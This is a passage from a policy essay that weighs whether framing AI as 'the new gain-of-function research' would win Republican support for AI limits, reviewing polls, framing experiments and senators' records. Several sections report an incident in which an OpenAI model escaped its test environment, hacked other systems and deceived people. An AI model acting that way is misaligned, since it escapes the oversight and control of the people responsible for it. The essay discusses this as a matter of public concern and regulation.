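The crime experiments also suggest that a metaphor affects which remedy people want. They want to fight crime when it is described as a beast and treat it when it is described as a virus. Conservatives who are angry about public money going to gain-of-function research will want to cut off grants, which AI companies barely depend on, and those who are angry about concealment will want subpoenas. Even if the analogy fully persuades a voter, that voter could want a Senate committee to grill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and still have no opinion about testing AI models.

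Researchers have tried other metaphors for AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments on 7,867 American adults, run between July 2022 and March 2023. Each had a control group that read nothing. The institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, had first tried seven metaphors in interviews, comparing AI with an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a router saw that cuts a groove. None involved a virus, and all were about AI reproducing society's biases, so they don't show how people respond to a warning about catastrophe.

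Drug approval is the comparison with the most relevant polling. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters that asked about federal oversight in eight ways. When the survey offered a choice between formal review "like new drugs" and a light touch, 68% chose review and 20% chose the light touch. When it asked only whether they supported a formal review before release, 65% did and 19% didn't. The two questions had different formats, and the institute did not randomly assign people to one or the other, so the three-point gap can't be attributed to the analogy. Support across the eight questions ran from 59% to 78%, with the drug question in the middle.

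The virus comparison might do better or worse than that. Drug approval is a system most people know and roughly trust, so a comparison to it gives people a model to copy. Comparing AI to gain-of-function research is more alarming because it points to a failure, but it gives less guidance on what to do.

### Moral reframing

Work by the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer popularized moral reframing. They started from research suggesting that liberals judge political questions mostly by harm and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity. Advocates usually argue from their own side's values, which fails to persuade the other side.

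In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Feinberg and Willer showed people pro-environmental messages that stressed either harm to nature or how filthy and contaminated pollution makes the world. The contamination version largely closed the gap between conservatives and liberals. In 2015 they reported similar results on other issues. Conservatives became more supportive of universal health care when the argument was about sick, uninsured people spreading disease, and of same-sex marriage when the argument described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals became more supportive of military spending when the argument was based on fairness.

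This looks promising for the gain-of-function frame, since something contaminated escaping from a laboratory is very close to a purity violation. But AI isn't contaminated in any obvious sense, and Borelli doesn't argue that it is. His article is about arrogant experts who won't restrain themselves. These experiments didn't test whether distrust of experts is a value that an argument can appeal to, like loyalty or purity, and it may be closer to an ordinary grudge.

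The experiments closest to AI concern surveillance and hiring. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three studies of American adults, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 participants. Participants read a moral argument against crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms, a practical argument against them, or, in the control group, neither. Both kinds of argument persuaded people. The moral arguments also made people see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, while the practical arguments had the opposite effect. The researchers worry that moralizing an issue makes people less willing to compromise on it.

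This matters because Borelli wants speed limits on AI and rejects a ban. A reader who comes to see AI development as a moral outrage on the scale of Wuhan may find speed limits contemptible, and may not want his senator to negotiate them with a Democrat. A practical argument would be safer if it persuades just as well. The experiments show that practical arguments can persuade, but the experiments involved different technologies, and neither the moral nor the practical messages mentioned viruses.

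A related survey suggests that moral language about AI can appeal to voters in general, but isn't enough by itself. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, showed people quotations from public figures with the names removed. The survey covered almost 6,200 Americans, with extra interviews in five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. Pope Leo's statement that builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment" was the most popular, with 60% of voters agreeing. Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man got 44% agreement. The investor Marc Andreessen also used moral language, calling the spread of AI an obligation to our children, but only 32% agreed with him.

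The survey measured agreement with the pope's call for caution, though, which is easy to give, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Even a voter who came to dislike AI companies might never call a senator. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis, reports mixed evidence that moral appeals change what people do.

### Party cues

*Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, tested how party cues affect people's policy views. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues by the time he took office in 2017, so Barber and Pope could tell some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. They didn't mention him to the rest. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they believed was his.

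If AI works the same way, a few words from Trump could matter more than any analogy. Borelli seems to understand this, because he presents limits on AI as the kind of step Trump has already taken on virology. Two weeks later, Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, so the strongest available cue worked against Borelli's argument.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which people talked with AI chatbots that took a side in politics, some of which defied what people expect of that side. When a chatbot from a person's own side disagreed with them, people felt less warm toward their own party and saw themselves as further from its members, but their views on the issues barely changed. By analogy, if another Republican, such as a senator, supplied the cue by unexpectedly calling for limits on AI, Republicans might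 think less of their party without becoming more supportive of the limits. The analogy is limited because a chatbot lacks a senator's standing and a single conversation may not have the same effect as a campaign.

AI has been unusually free of party cues until recently. *How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of legislators with case studies and finds early support for AI policy in both parties, even for fairly controversial kinds of regulation. The support crossed party lines partly because nobody had yet told legislators which side to take. As late as March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) were asking 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI to explain why it had not become strongly polarizing.

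That may be changing. The Axios Harris reputation poll found that Republicans and Democrats had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but two years later Republicans' opinions had improved and Democrats' had worsened (Washington Times, 2026). President Trump champions the industry, though the poll can't show that he caused the shift. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divisions, and that politicians could easily exploit them.

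Naming Fauci would attach a party cue to AI safety. That could help with Republicans, for whom the existing cues increasingly favor the industry. But AI safety has had support from both parties in large part because it isn't known as a partisan issue, and naming Fauci would make it look like one.

### What happens when people read warnings about AI

The most useful evidence for someone in Borelli's position comes from focus groups in which people turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and in August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found this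 fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, the full story of the attack on Hugging Face came out. Engagious replaced the chief executives in its script with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, many were horrified, and the firm describes a sizable persuasive effect. People started mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, though the new script also included a mention of Hollywood.

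This supports Borelli's use of "lab leaks", which were real incidents involving AI and seem to be what conservatives respond to. It counts against his appeal to the 1,370 worried employees of AI companies, which looks a lot like the argument that failed in July. The groups also became alarmed without anyone mentioning a virus. If an account of the Hugging Face attack is persuasive by itself, bringing up Fauci and gain-of-function research may add nothing.

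These were focus groups, though, with no control group and no reported sample size. The firm also changed several parts of the script at once, for instance replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Some of the improvement might have come from those other changes or from having different participants.

Conservatives in the groups accepted government regulation grudgingly. They distrust bureaucracy, so they preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". These measures included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Participants in the first round had supported them whether or not they feared catastrophe. Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men favored a binding international agreement, which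 is roughly Borelli's plan.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about human extinction ranked last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly overall and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which the researchers attributed to a concern with security.

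The gain-of-function frame resembles a message about weapons in some ways and a message about extinction in others. Its danger is physical and familiar, and most adults remember the pandemic, so it lacks the remoteness that Trippenbach and colleagues blame for the failure of extinction messages. But it uses that danger to point to a different, more abstract one. The ranking doesn't show which kind of message the frame resembles more. It also doesn't show whether any message changed an opinion, because the most compelling of four messages can still persuade nobody.

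The largest experiments on how framing affects opinion are in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three studies in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Throughout, people worried more about immediate harms than about extinction.

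Five alarming headlines change beliefs a little. The main results don't separate Republicans from Democrats, and they cover what people think AI could do, not what they want the government to do. There is some reason to think these beliefs affect policy preferences. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had people choose between designs for AI regulation, and those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a much stronger preference for rules that put safety over innovation. But the study didn't manipulate how worried people were, so the link may exist only because people who like safety rules for other reasons also tend to worry about AI.

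The same experiment has a more encouraging result for the frame. People on the left preferred government regulation to industry self-regulation only modestly more than people on the right did, though the researchers had expected a large difference. Self-regulation is the grievance that carries over best from virology to AI, and conservatives apparently need little persuading against it.

A long conversation may persuade people more than a headline does. At Harvard in March 2026, 89 people filled in the same survey before and after a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody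 lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs. The attendees were an unusual, self-selected group, and there was no control group, but the pattern fits Tegmark's failure to change Dean Ball's mind. The comparison will probably work best on people who haven't thought about AI much.

They are also the people the other side can reach. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidizing it. Engagious, by contrast, found that its groups disbelieved most of an optimistic script about miracle cures and abundant food. Some good news about AI evidently persuades people, and the companies have the money to keep testing messages until they find ones that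 do.

### Adding up the two parties

Suppose the comparison does move Republicans toward limits on AI but puts off Democrats. The change in total support is then:

Net change = (Republican share × share reached × shift) + (Democratic share × share reached × shift)

In an invented example, each party makes up 45% of voters, and the other 10% don't change their views. A campaign reaches 30% of Republicans and raises support among those it reaches by 4 points. It also reaches 10% of Democrats and lowers support among them by 3 points. Republicans contribute 0.45 × 0.30 × 4 = 0.54 points and Democrats 0.45 × 0.10 × −3 = −0.135, so overall support rises by about 0.4 points.

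Now suppose the campaign spreads beyond its intended audience, so that 30% of each party hears it, and Republicans move by only 2 points while Democrats still move by −3. The sum becomes 0.27 − 0.405, a loss of about 0.14 points.

If the two parties are the same size, the net effect depends on whether the share of people reached, multiplied by the average shift among them, is larger for Republicans or Democrats. In the first case, the campaign would still break even if it reached 40% of Democrats. In the second, it would lose ground if it reached more than 20% of them. An article in the Washington Examiner mostly reaches conservatives, but if a senator called AI developers the new Faucis, the national networks would cover it the same day and Democrats would hear it too.

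All these numbers are small. Even if the campaign reached every Republican and no Democrats, and raised Republican support by 4 points, total support would rise by only 1.8 points.

The comparison could still be useful, because politicians don't give every voter equal weight as the formula does. A Republican senator who fears a primary challenge cares about Republican voters, so a 4-point shift among them might matter to him even if opinion in the country as a whole hasn't moved. But a gain among Republicans won't reassure a Democratic committee chair. The formula also treats the shifts as permanent, when the effect of a single message usually fades.

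### The missing test

A decent experiment could replace most of this guesswork. It would randomly assign people to four groups. The three messages would be about the same length, include the same request and have no author's name.

| Group | What people read | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Nothing before the questions | Where opinion starts |
| Plain AI risk | The Hugging Face attack, and a request for independent safety tests | Against no message: whether a warning about AI works at all |
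| Frame without COVID names | The same, with AI compared to the experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets | Against the plain warning: what the analogy adds |
| Frame with Fauci and Wuhan | The same, with Fauci and the Wuhan laboratory in place of the ferrets | Against the ferret version: what the names add |

It's important that the Hugging Face attack appears in all three messages. If the framed versions called it a "lab leak" and the plain version left it out, the alarm that the attack causes on its own would look like an effect of the frame.

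How many people would this take? In experiments on climate change, attempts at persuasion moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations on average, which is equivalent to 4 points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 54%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.04² ≈ 2,440

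That is about 2,500 people per group, or 10,000 for all four. If the true effect is 2 points, the requirement roughly quadruples.

Showing that the parties respond differently is harder. The researchers would have to subtract the change among Democrats from the change among Republicans, and each change is already a difference between two groups, so random error from four groups piles up:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.25 / 0.04² = 4,900

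Detecting a 4-point difference between the parties' responses takes about 5,000 people per group in each party. With four groups and two parties, that is 40,000 people, nearly four times as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited across all three of their studies. An advocate on a budget could test 10,000 Republicans alone, which would show whether the comparison works on its intended audience but not how much support it loses among other people.

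Researchers should choose the survey's questions as carefully as its messages. Large majorities already support safety tests for AI in principle, so a message could raise that support only slightly. Support for Borelli's less familiar proposals, such as limiting the pace of development, would have more room to grow. The survey should also ask whether people want independent testing, an end to public funding or hearings with the executives, since the comparison could increase support for one of these without the others. Giving people the chance to write to their senator would show whether any of them care enough to act, and asking the same questions again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

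None of the four groups would isolate the messenger's effect, because naming Fauci brings in both a party cue and a grievance. Separating the two would require another experiment that varies what people believe their party wants. *Uncertain Signals* (Ma and Miles, 2025) did this for trade by randomly varying each party's supposed position on a hypothetical free trade agreement. The AI version would tell some Republicans that their party's leaders support independent safety tests and tell others that the leaders oppose them, then measure how much of the comparison's effect remains.

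## What Republican voters already think about AI and about virus research

Polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest that most Republicans already want the government to do more about AI, while a 2025 poll found that only about half of them favored restricting gain-of-function research. The comparison therefore has less to offer than it would if Republican voters opposed limits on AI and strongly supported limits on risky virology.

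### AI rules are popular with Republicans

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, compared with 76% of Democrats. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults for the poll from September 24 to 28, 2026. This was two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and leaders of AI companies were already calling for a slowdown.

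The parties were closer on what the government should aim for. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The shares were similar among Republicans and Democrats. But Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with China, and less likely to stress the environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

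It's easy to call something important when the question doesn't mention a downside or an alternative. A University of Georgia poll offered more of a choice. It reached 1,000 likely Georgia voters by telephone between October 7 and 15 and asked whether the government should do more to regulate AI, as opposed to companies regulating themselves. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats favored more government regulation. One state can't represent the country, but most of the Republicans polled agreed with something very close to the complaint about self-regulation that carries over best from virology to AI, and they did so without being told anything about viruses.

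Cawley (2026) reported in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* that people in both parties wanted more regulation in June, before the Hugging Face attack, so the incidents of July to September didn't create this support. They may have increased it, but these polls can't show a trend because they asked different questions of different people. The AI Policy Institute's June survey found majority support for federal oversight under every question wording, but it deserves some extra caution because the institute favors regulation.

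Support weakens when slowing down might mean losing to China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll from September in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

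There may be few Republican voters left to persuade about outside oversight of AI companies. Borelli's "speed limits" are harder to sell, so more voters would need to be persuaded by the comparison.

### About half would restrict virus research

In May 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,140 American citizens whether they supported "restricting gain of function research on pathogens and toxins that could increase their harmfulness". YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025) breaks down the answers by party:

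| Group | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| Independents | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| Democrats | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| 2024 Trump voters | 59% | 24% | 17% |

Only 337 Republicans answered, so the margin of error is at least 5 points and this may or may not have been a majority. Democrats felt more strongly than Republicans, with 44% of Democrats strongly opposing the restrictions and 32% of Republicans strongly supporting them.

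The responses may reflect views of Trump as much as views of virus research. He had signed his order on dangerous gain-of-function research two days before the survey began, and the survey listed the restrictions alongside reopening Alcatraz as a prison and putting a 100% tariff on foreign movies. The item didn't mention Trump, but anyone who followed the news could recognize his agenda. That probably pushed Democrats toward opposing the restrictions and Republicans toward supporting them.

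Republicans gave a very different answer to a question that mentioned cures. *Poll*, Schulte's article for The Hill, describes a June 2021 survey in which 950 registered voters were asked whether medical research should keep working with viruses to find cures, even if this might create deadlier mutations, or should stop, even if vaccines and cures came more slowly. Among Republicans, 58% wanted the research to continue, as did 77% of Democrats. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because Republican opinion may have hardened between 2021 and 2025. But an opponent of the comparison could bring up cures too, and AI companies promise many of them.

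Most Republican voters support medical research in general. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Voters’ Attitudes About Federal Funding for Cancer Research* (2025) found that 86% of Republicans, and 85% of people who called themselves MAGA supporters, favored spending taxpayers' money on it. The association has an interest in that result, and its question mentioned fighting diseases. But in a 2025 survey from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, 48% of Republicans also wanted more money for medical research, and only 15% wanted cuts. The same survey found that trust in scientists had fallen sharply since 2020, especially among Republicans, so many of them apparently trust scientists less but still want to fund their work.

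### Half of Republicans don't know the term

In May 2026, the polling firm Rasmussen Reports asked 1,060 likely voters how familiar they were with "gain of function" virus research. *63% Suspect COVID-19 Cover-Up* (2026) reports that 38% said they were familiar with it, including 50% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats. People tend to overstate what they know in surveys, so the true figures may be lower. Rasmussen Reports' full survey tables, *Crosstabs* (2026), show that only 18% of Republicans said they were very familiar with it, close to the 15% of Democrats who did.

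More Republicans had an opinion of Fauci than knew about gain-of-function research. Pollsters briefly defined the research, then asked voters whether he had told the truth about government funding for it. Among Republicans, 56% said no, as did 35% of all voters who had just said they were not at all familiar with the subject. The voters in that second group may have been reacting to the definition or to what they already thought of Fauci.

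"AI is the new gain-of-function research" will mean little to half of Republicans without an explanation, so leading with Fauci is tempting for a writer in Borelli's position. Readers would understand "AI developers are the new Fauci" immediately, but that comparison relies on the party cue and leaves out most of the analogy.

### Do the same people hold both views?

Even if most Republicans want AI rules and about half want limits on virus research, the polls don't show that the same voters want both, because none has published the same people's answers on both subjects. Rasmussen Reports included no question about AI in its May survey. YouGov published no AI question alongside the one on gain-of-function research, although it withheld the answers to 85 other questions.

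In the polls, about 60 of every 100 Republican voters want more AI regulation and about 50 want to restrict virus research. With these round numbers, at least 10 of the 100 must want both, because 60 and 50 add up to 110, and at most 50 can. If the two opinions are unrelated, 30 want both, which is 60% of 50.

| How the views overlap | Want both | Want only AI rules | Want only virus limits | Want neither |
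|---|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| No connection | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| As much as possible | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

The analogy might persuade only the voters who want limits on virus research but not on AI, because they already accept the premise about risky research and haven't applied it to AI. If the overlap is as large as it can be, there are no such voters, since everyone who wants virus limits already supports AI rules. If the two views are unconnected, there are 20, and a message that persuaded one in five of them would raise support for AI rules from 60 to 64.

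With the smallest overlap, every opponent of AI rules is also a critic of virology. This case looks most promising because it has 40 people to convert, but it would be a strange coincidence unless something about criticizing virology made people less willing to regulate AI. An advocate would want to know what that was before building a campaign on the comparison.

*Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory*, from the advocacy group America's New Majority Project, argues that such a widespread belief makes Americans more likely to support a ban on gain-of-function research. But while 53% of Democrats held that belief, YouGov found that only 20% of Democrats favored even restricting the research. If belief in a laboratory leak doesn't reliably lead people to support restrictions on the research suspected of causing it, nobody should assume that it leads them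 to support restrictions on AI.

The limited evidence isn't encouraging for the comparison, because the groups more worried about AI seem less supportive of restricting virus research. Democrats worry more than Republicans about the speed of AI and are much less willing to restrict virus research. Adults under 30 are more worried about AI's speed than those over 60, but 26% of them backed the virus restrictions in YouGov's survey, compared with 34% of people 65 and over. These are differences between groups, so Republicans who worry about AI might still be more likely than other Republicans to support the restrictions.

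A pollster could cheaply measure how Republicans' views on AI relate to their views on virus research by adding a question on each to a survey of 1,000 Republicans and publishing the cross-tabulated answers. Half the sample should get the virus question first and half the AI question first, because thinking about dangerous virus research might change how people answer the AI question. Comparing the two halves would also give a crude first test of whether the analogy persuades Republicans.

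### Agreement without much pressure

If most Republican voters already favor rules for AI companies, the comparison to gain-of-function research can't increase support for them much. It could still make these voters care more about the issue than they do now.

In November, exit polls found that big majorities opposed having an AI data center built in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed one in their area too, but predominantly voted Republican anyway. Over half of all voters called data centers a major factor, but other issues mattered more to them. Opposition to data centers is also an imperfect measure of opinion about frontier AI, because people object to the water and electricity the centers use, and someone could do so without having any opinion about AI. The two attitudes are at least related, since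 voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose data centers.

A Republican senator could conclude from this that he can safely ignore his voters on AI, though one in a competitive state might be less sure. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centers a central part of his campaign and won the seat for the Democrats, and voters who opposed building them locally backed him, according to CBS News (2026). That doesn't prove the issue won him votes, because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers anyway.

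Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. Among other September polls, Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reports a significant Democratic advantage a week later. A Republican officeholder who took up AI safety therefore wouldn't obviously be adopting a Democratic cause.

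Comparing AI development to gain-of-function research might supply the missing political pressure. In YouGov's survey, 40% of Trump voters strongly supported restricting that research, and people who feel strongly about an issue are more likely to call their senators.

In the Rasmussen Reports tables, 65% of voters who strongly approve of Trump said they were familiar with gain-of-function research, compared with 40% of those who somewhat approve of him. Among the strong approvers, 74% thought Fauci hadn't told the truth about funding it. The comparison between AI and this research therefore makes most sense to Trump's firmest supporters, but they are probably also the voters most inclined to believe him when he calls an AI takeover a hoax.

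Officeholders are therefore the main obstacle to AI rules. Two-thirds of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but that hadn't led him to regulate it. The comparison could instead help a Republican senator who already wants to act explain himself to constituents who dislike regulation. He could tell them that he is treating AI companies as he treated the virologists. They would only have to find this explanation acceptable, even if it didn't change their views.

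### Other appeals to conservatives

Advocates can also talk to conservatives about jobs, children, religion or the power of technology companies. No known messaging study has tested the virus comparison against any of these, so the best available guide is how well each performs on its own.

Messages about jobs and children look strongest. They came top in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, and protecting workers was one of the most widely shared priorities in the AP-NORC poll. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the AP that his main worry was driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. He didn't need an analogy to see the problem. These messages win agreement easily, but much of it is agreement to measures that don't affect the development of frontier AI. A politician can respond to Theusch by restricting driverless trucks, and to a worried parent by restricting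 chatbots for children.

There is less evidence that religious language works with Republican voters. Pope Leo's words did best in Toscano and Stone's survey, but that result was for voters in general, and he wasn't asking for a law.

Distrust of technology companies fits frontier AI better, because it leads directly to the question of who should check their work. But Republicans may not be as hostile to the companies as this appeal assumes. In the Axios Harris poll, their opinion of AI companies improved over the two years to 2026. One Georgia Republican, Julie Durham, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that she jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend. She also worries about where her personal information goes, and wants both the government and the companies to be accountable. She already supports outside checks, but might not believe a message that portrays AI developers as reckless villains.

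The closest alternative to the virus comparison is a call to keep AI under human control. It addresses the same danger and supports the same kinds of remedy, such as safety tests and a way to shut systems down. About eight in ten adults consider human control highly important, with little difference between the parties. Half of Republicans and a fifth of Democrats supported restricting gain-of-function research, and most voters don't know what the term means. An advocate who can use only one message should choose human control, at least until an experiment shows that the virus comparison makes the case more persuasive.

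Unlike the plain demand, the virus comparison has a precedent. A Republican president restricted a whole class of research because of what it might do, while the origin of COVID-19 was still in dispute. This may not matter much to a truck driver in Minnesota, but it could matter to a senator who worries that regulating AI would look like betraying his party.

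## How the Senate's critics of gain-of-function research have acted on AI

Six Republican senators have prominently attacked gain-of-function research, but they have no common position on AI. They look like natural targets for the comparison because they already believe that experts took dangerous risks without adequate oversight. Josh Hawley of Missouri and John Kennedy of Louisiana have proposed binding rules for AI companies, while Rand Paul, the best-known virology critic in the Senate, blocked Kennedy's bill. The other three have no known bill on frontier AI, and none of the six is known to have likened AI development to gain-of-function research.

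### Six records

| Senator | On virology | On AI | After the 2026 election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand Paul, Kentucky | Wrote the Risky Research Review Act; led the pursuit of Fauci | Opposed a freeze on state AI laws; blocked Kennedy's bill and proposed a study | Stays, but loses his committee chair |
| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Sponsored the 2023 law ordering the release of intelligence on COVID-19's origins | Opposed the freeze; proposed compulsory federal evaluation of advanced AI | Stays |
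| John Kennedy, Louisiana | Questioned Fauci in 2021 about American money that went to Wuhan | Proposed compulsory shutdown mechanisms | Stays |
| Roger Marshall, Kansas | Proposed a moratorium on federal grants to institutions that do gain-of-function research | No known bill on frontier AI | Lost his seat |
| Joni Ernst, Iowa | Wrote a 2021 amendment against federal funding for the Wuhan institute | No known bill on frontier AI | Did not run; a Democrat won the seat |
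| Ron Johnson, Wisconsin | Pressed health agencies for pandemic records | No known bill on frontier AI | Stays |

Most of these senators' efforts on virology concerned money or records. Marshall and Ernst wanted to cut off federal funding, and Hawley and Johnson wanted the government to release what it knew. Only Paul proposed a new body to judge how dangerous an experiment is. The complaints about funding and secrecy apply less well to AI than the complaint about self-regulation.

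Kennedy has the weakest record on virology of the six. He is on the list mainly because he asked Fauci at a May 2021 hearing how Fauci could know that the Wuhan researchers hadn't lied about what they did with the money. Without him, the list would include only one senator who has proposed binding rules for AI.

Six senators are too few to show whether critics of virology are more likely to want limits on AI. Two of the six have proposed binding rules. At the same rate, about 16 of the Senate's other 47 Republicans would have done so, but there is no known count of how many have. Some Republicans who aren't prominent virology critics have also been active on AI. In September 2026, John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, were negotiating an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing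 catastrophe* (2026) describes a draft idea that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products.

### Kennedy's bill and Paul's objection

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require companies that sell advanced AI models in the United States to include a way to shut them down. On September 16, 2026, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which meant a single objection would block the request.

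He argued that people must be able to turn off an AI system that has become uncontrollable, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). In the worst case, he said, advances such as recursive self-improvement could put a model beyond effective human control. The companies, not the federal government, would control the switch, and he said he aimed to balance innovation and public safety.

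Paul objected, saying Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, because AI will be used throughout the economy and an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected this, saying another congressional study could cause more delay.

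The next day Paul told reporters that regulating "an entire industry" in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy". He wanted Congress to hear from people who work in AI and debate how to organize regulation, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy told Fox he saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for acting. He admitted his bill was imperfect, but argued that lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", as The New York Sun reported.

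Paul's complaint about procedure is reasonable. Bills that pass by unanimous consent usually get little or no debate, and this one would have put a new duty on a whole industry. He had taken his own virology bill through negotiations with a Democrat and two committee votes. But that bill also shows why Kennedy was impatient. Paul first introduced it in 2024, and it still hasn't had a floor vote. Congress has been studying AI for even longer. Fox noted that Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate, met lawmakers and technology executives three years earlier to sketch a plan for AI, and that Congress had passed no guardrails since.

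Kennedy's bill was also weaker than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. A company would decide for itself whether there was an emergency, even if shutting the system down would be very expensive, so companies would still largely regulate themselves. A switch in the company's own data center also might not stop copies of the system that had spread to other people's computers, which is close to the worst case Kennedy described.

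President Trump had dismissed fears of an AI takeover two days earlier, but Paul probably did not object out of deference to him. Paul had opposed Trump's main budget bill in 2025, and the committee he proposed would have studied the danger that Trump dismissed.

The episode also does not show that Paul was alone in opposing the bill. Kennedy faced pushback from both parties before he went to the floor, according to The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’*. Any other senator who disliked the bill could have stayed quiet and let Paul stop it.

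Paul is asking for a bipartisan inquiry before anyone acts on AI, but he has been much less cautious about Fauci. When his committee debated holding Fauci in contempt, an opponent of the resolution complained that the investigation lacked bipartisan participation and sought to confirm "predetermined conclusions", according to Rev's transcript, *Fauci Contempt Vote*. Paul answered that the investigation had been exceptionally transparent.

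The difference may come from how much Paul thinks he knows. He has been arguing about Wuhan since 2021 and is sure that scientists took an unacceptable risk, but he says he doesn't yet understand AI well enough to regulate it. Anyone making the comparison assumes that the danger of AI is as clear as the danger Paul sees in virology. To persuade him, they would first have to supply evidence of AI's danger that doesn't come from COVID-19.

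### Hawley's evaluation bill

Hawley took up the risks of advanced AI well before the attack on Hugging Face. On September 29, 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would work as follows:

- The Department of Energy would set up a testing program within 90 days of the bill becoming law.
- Developers would have to take part if they used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a system. On request, they would hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves.
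- The program would estimate how likely each system was to cause certain incidents, including escaping human control, deceiving its operators or helping a foreign adversary build a weapon.
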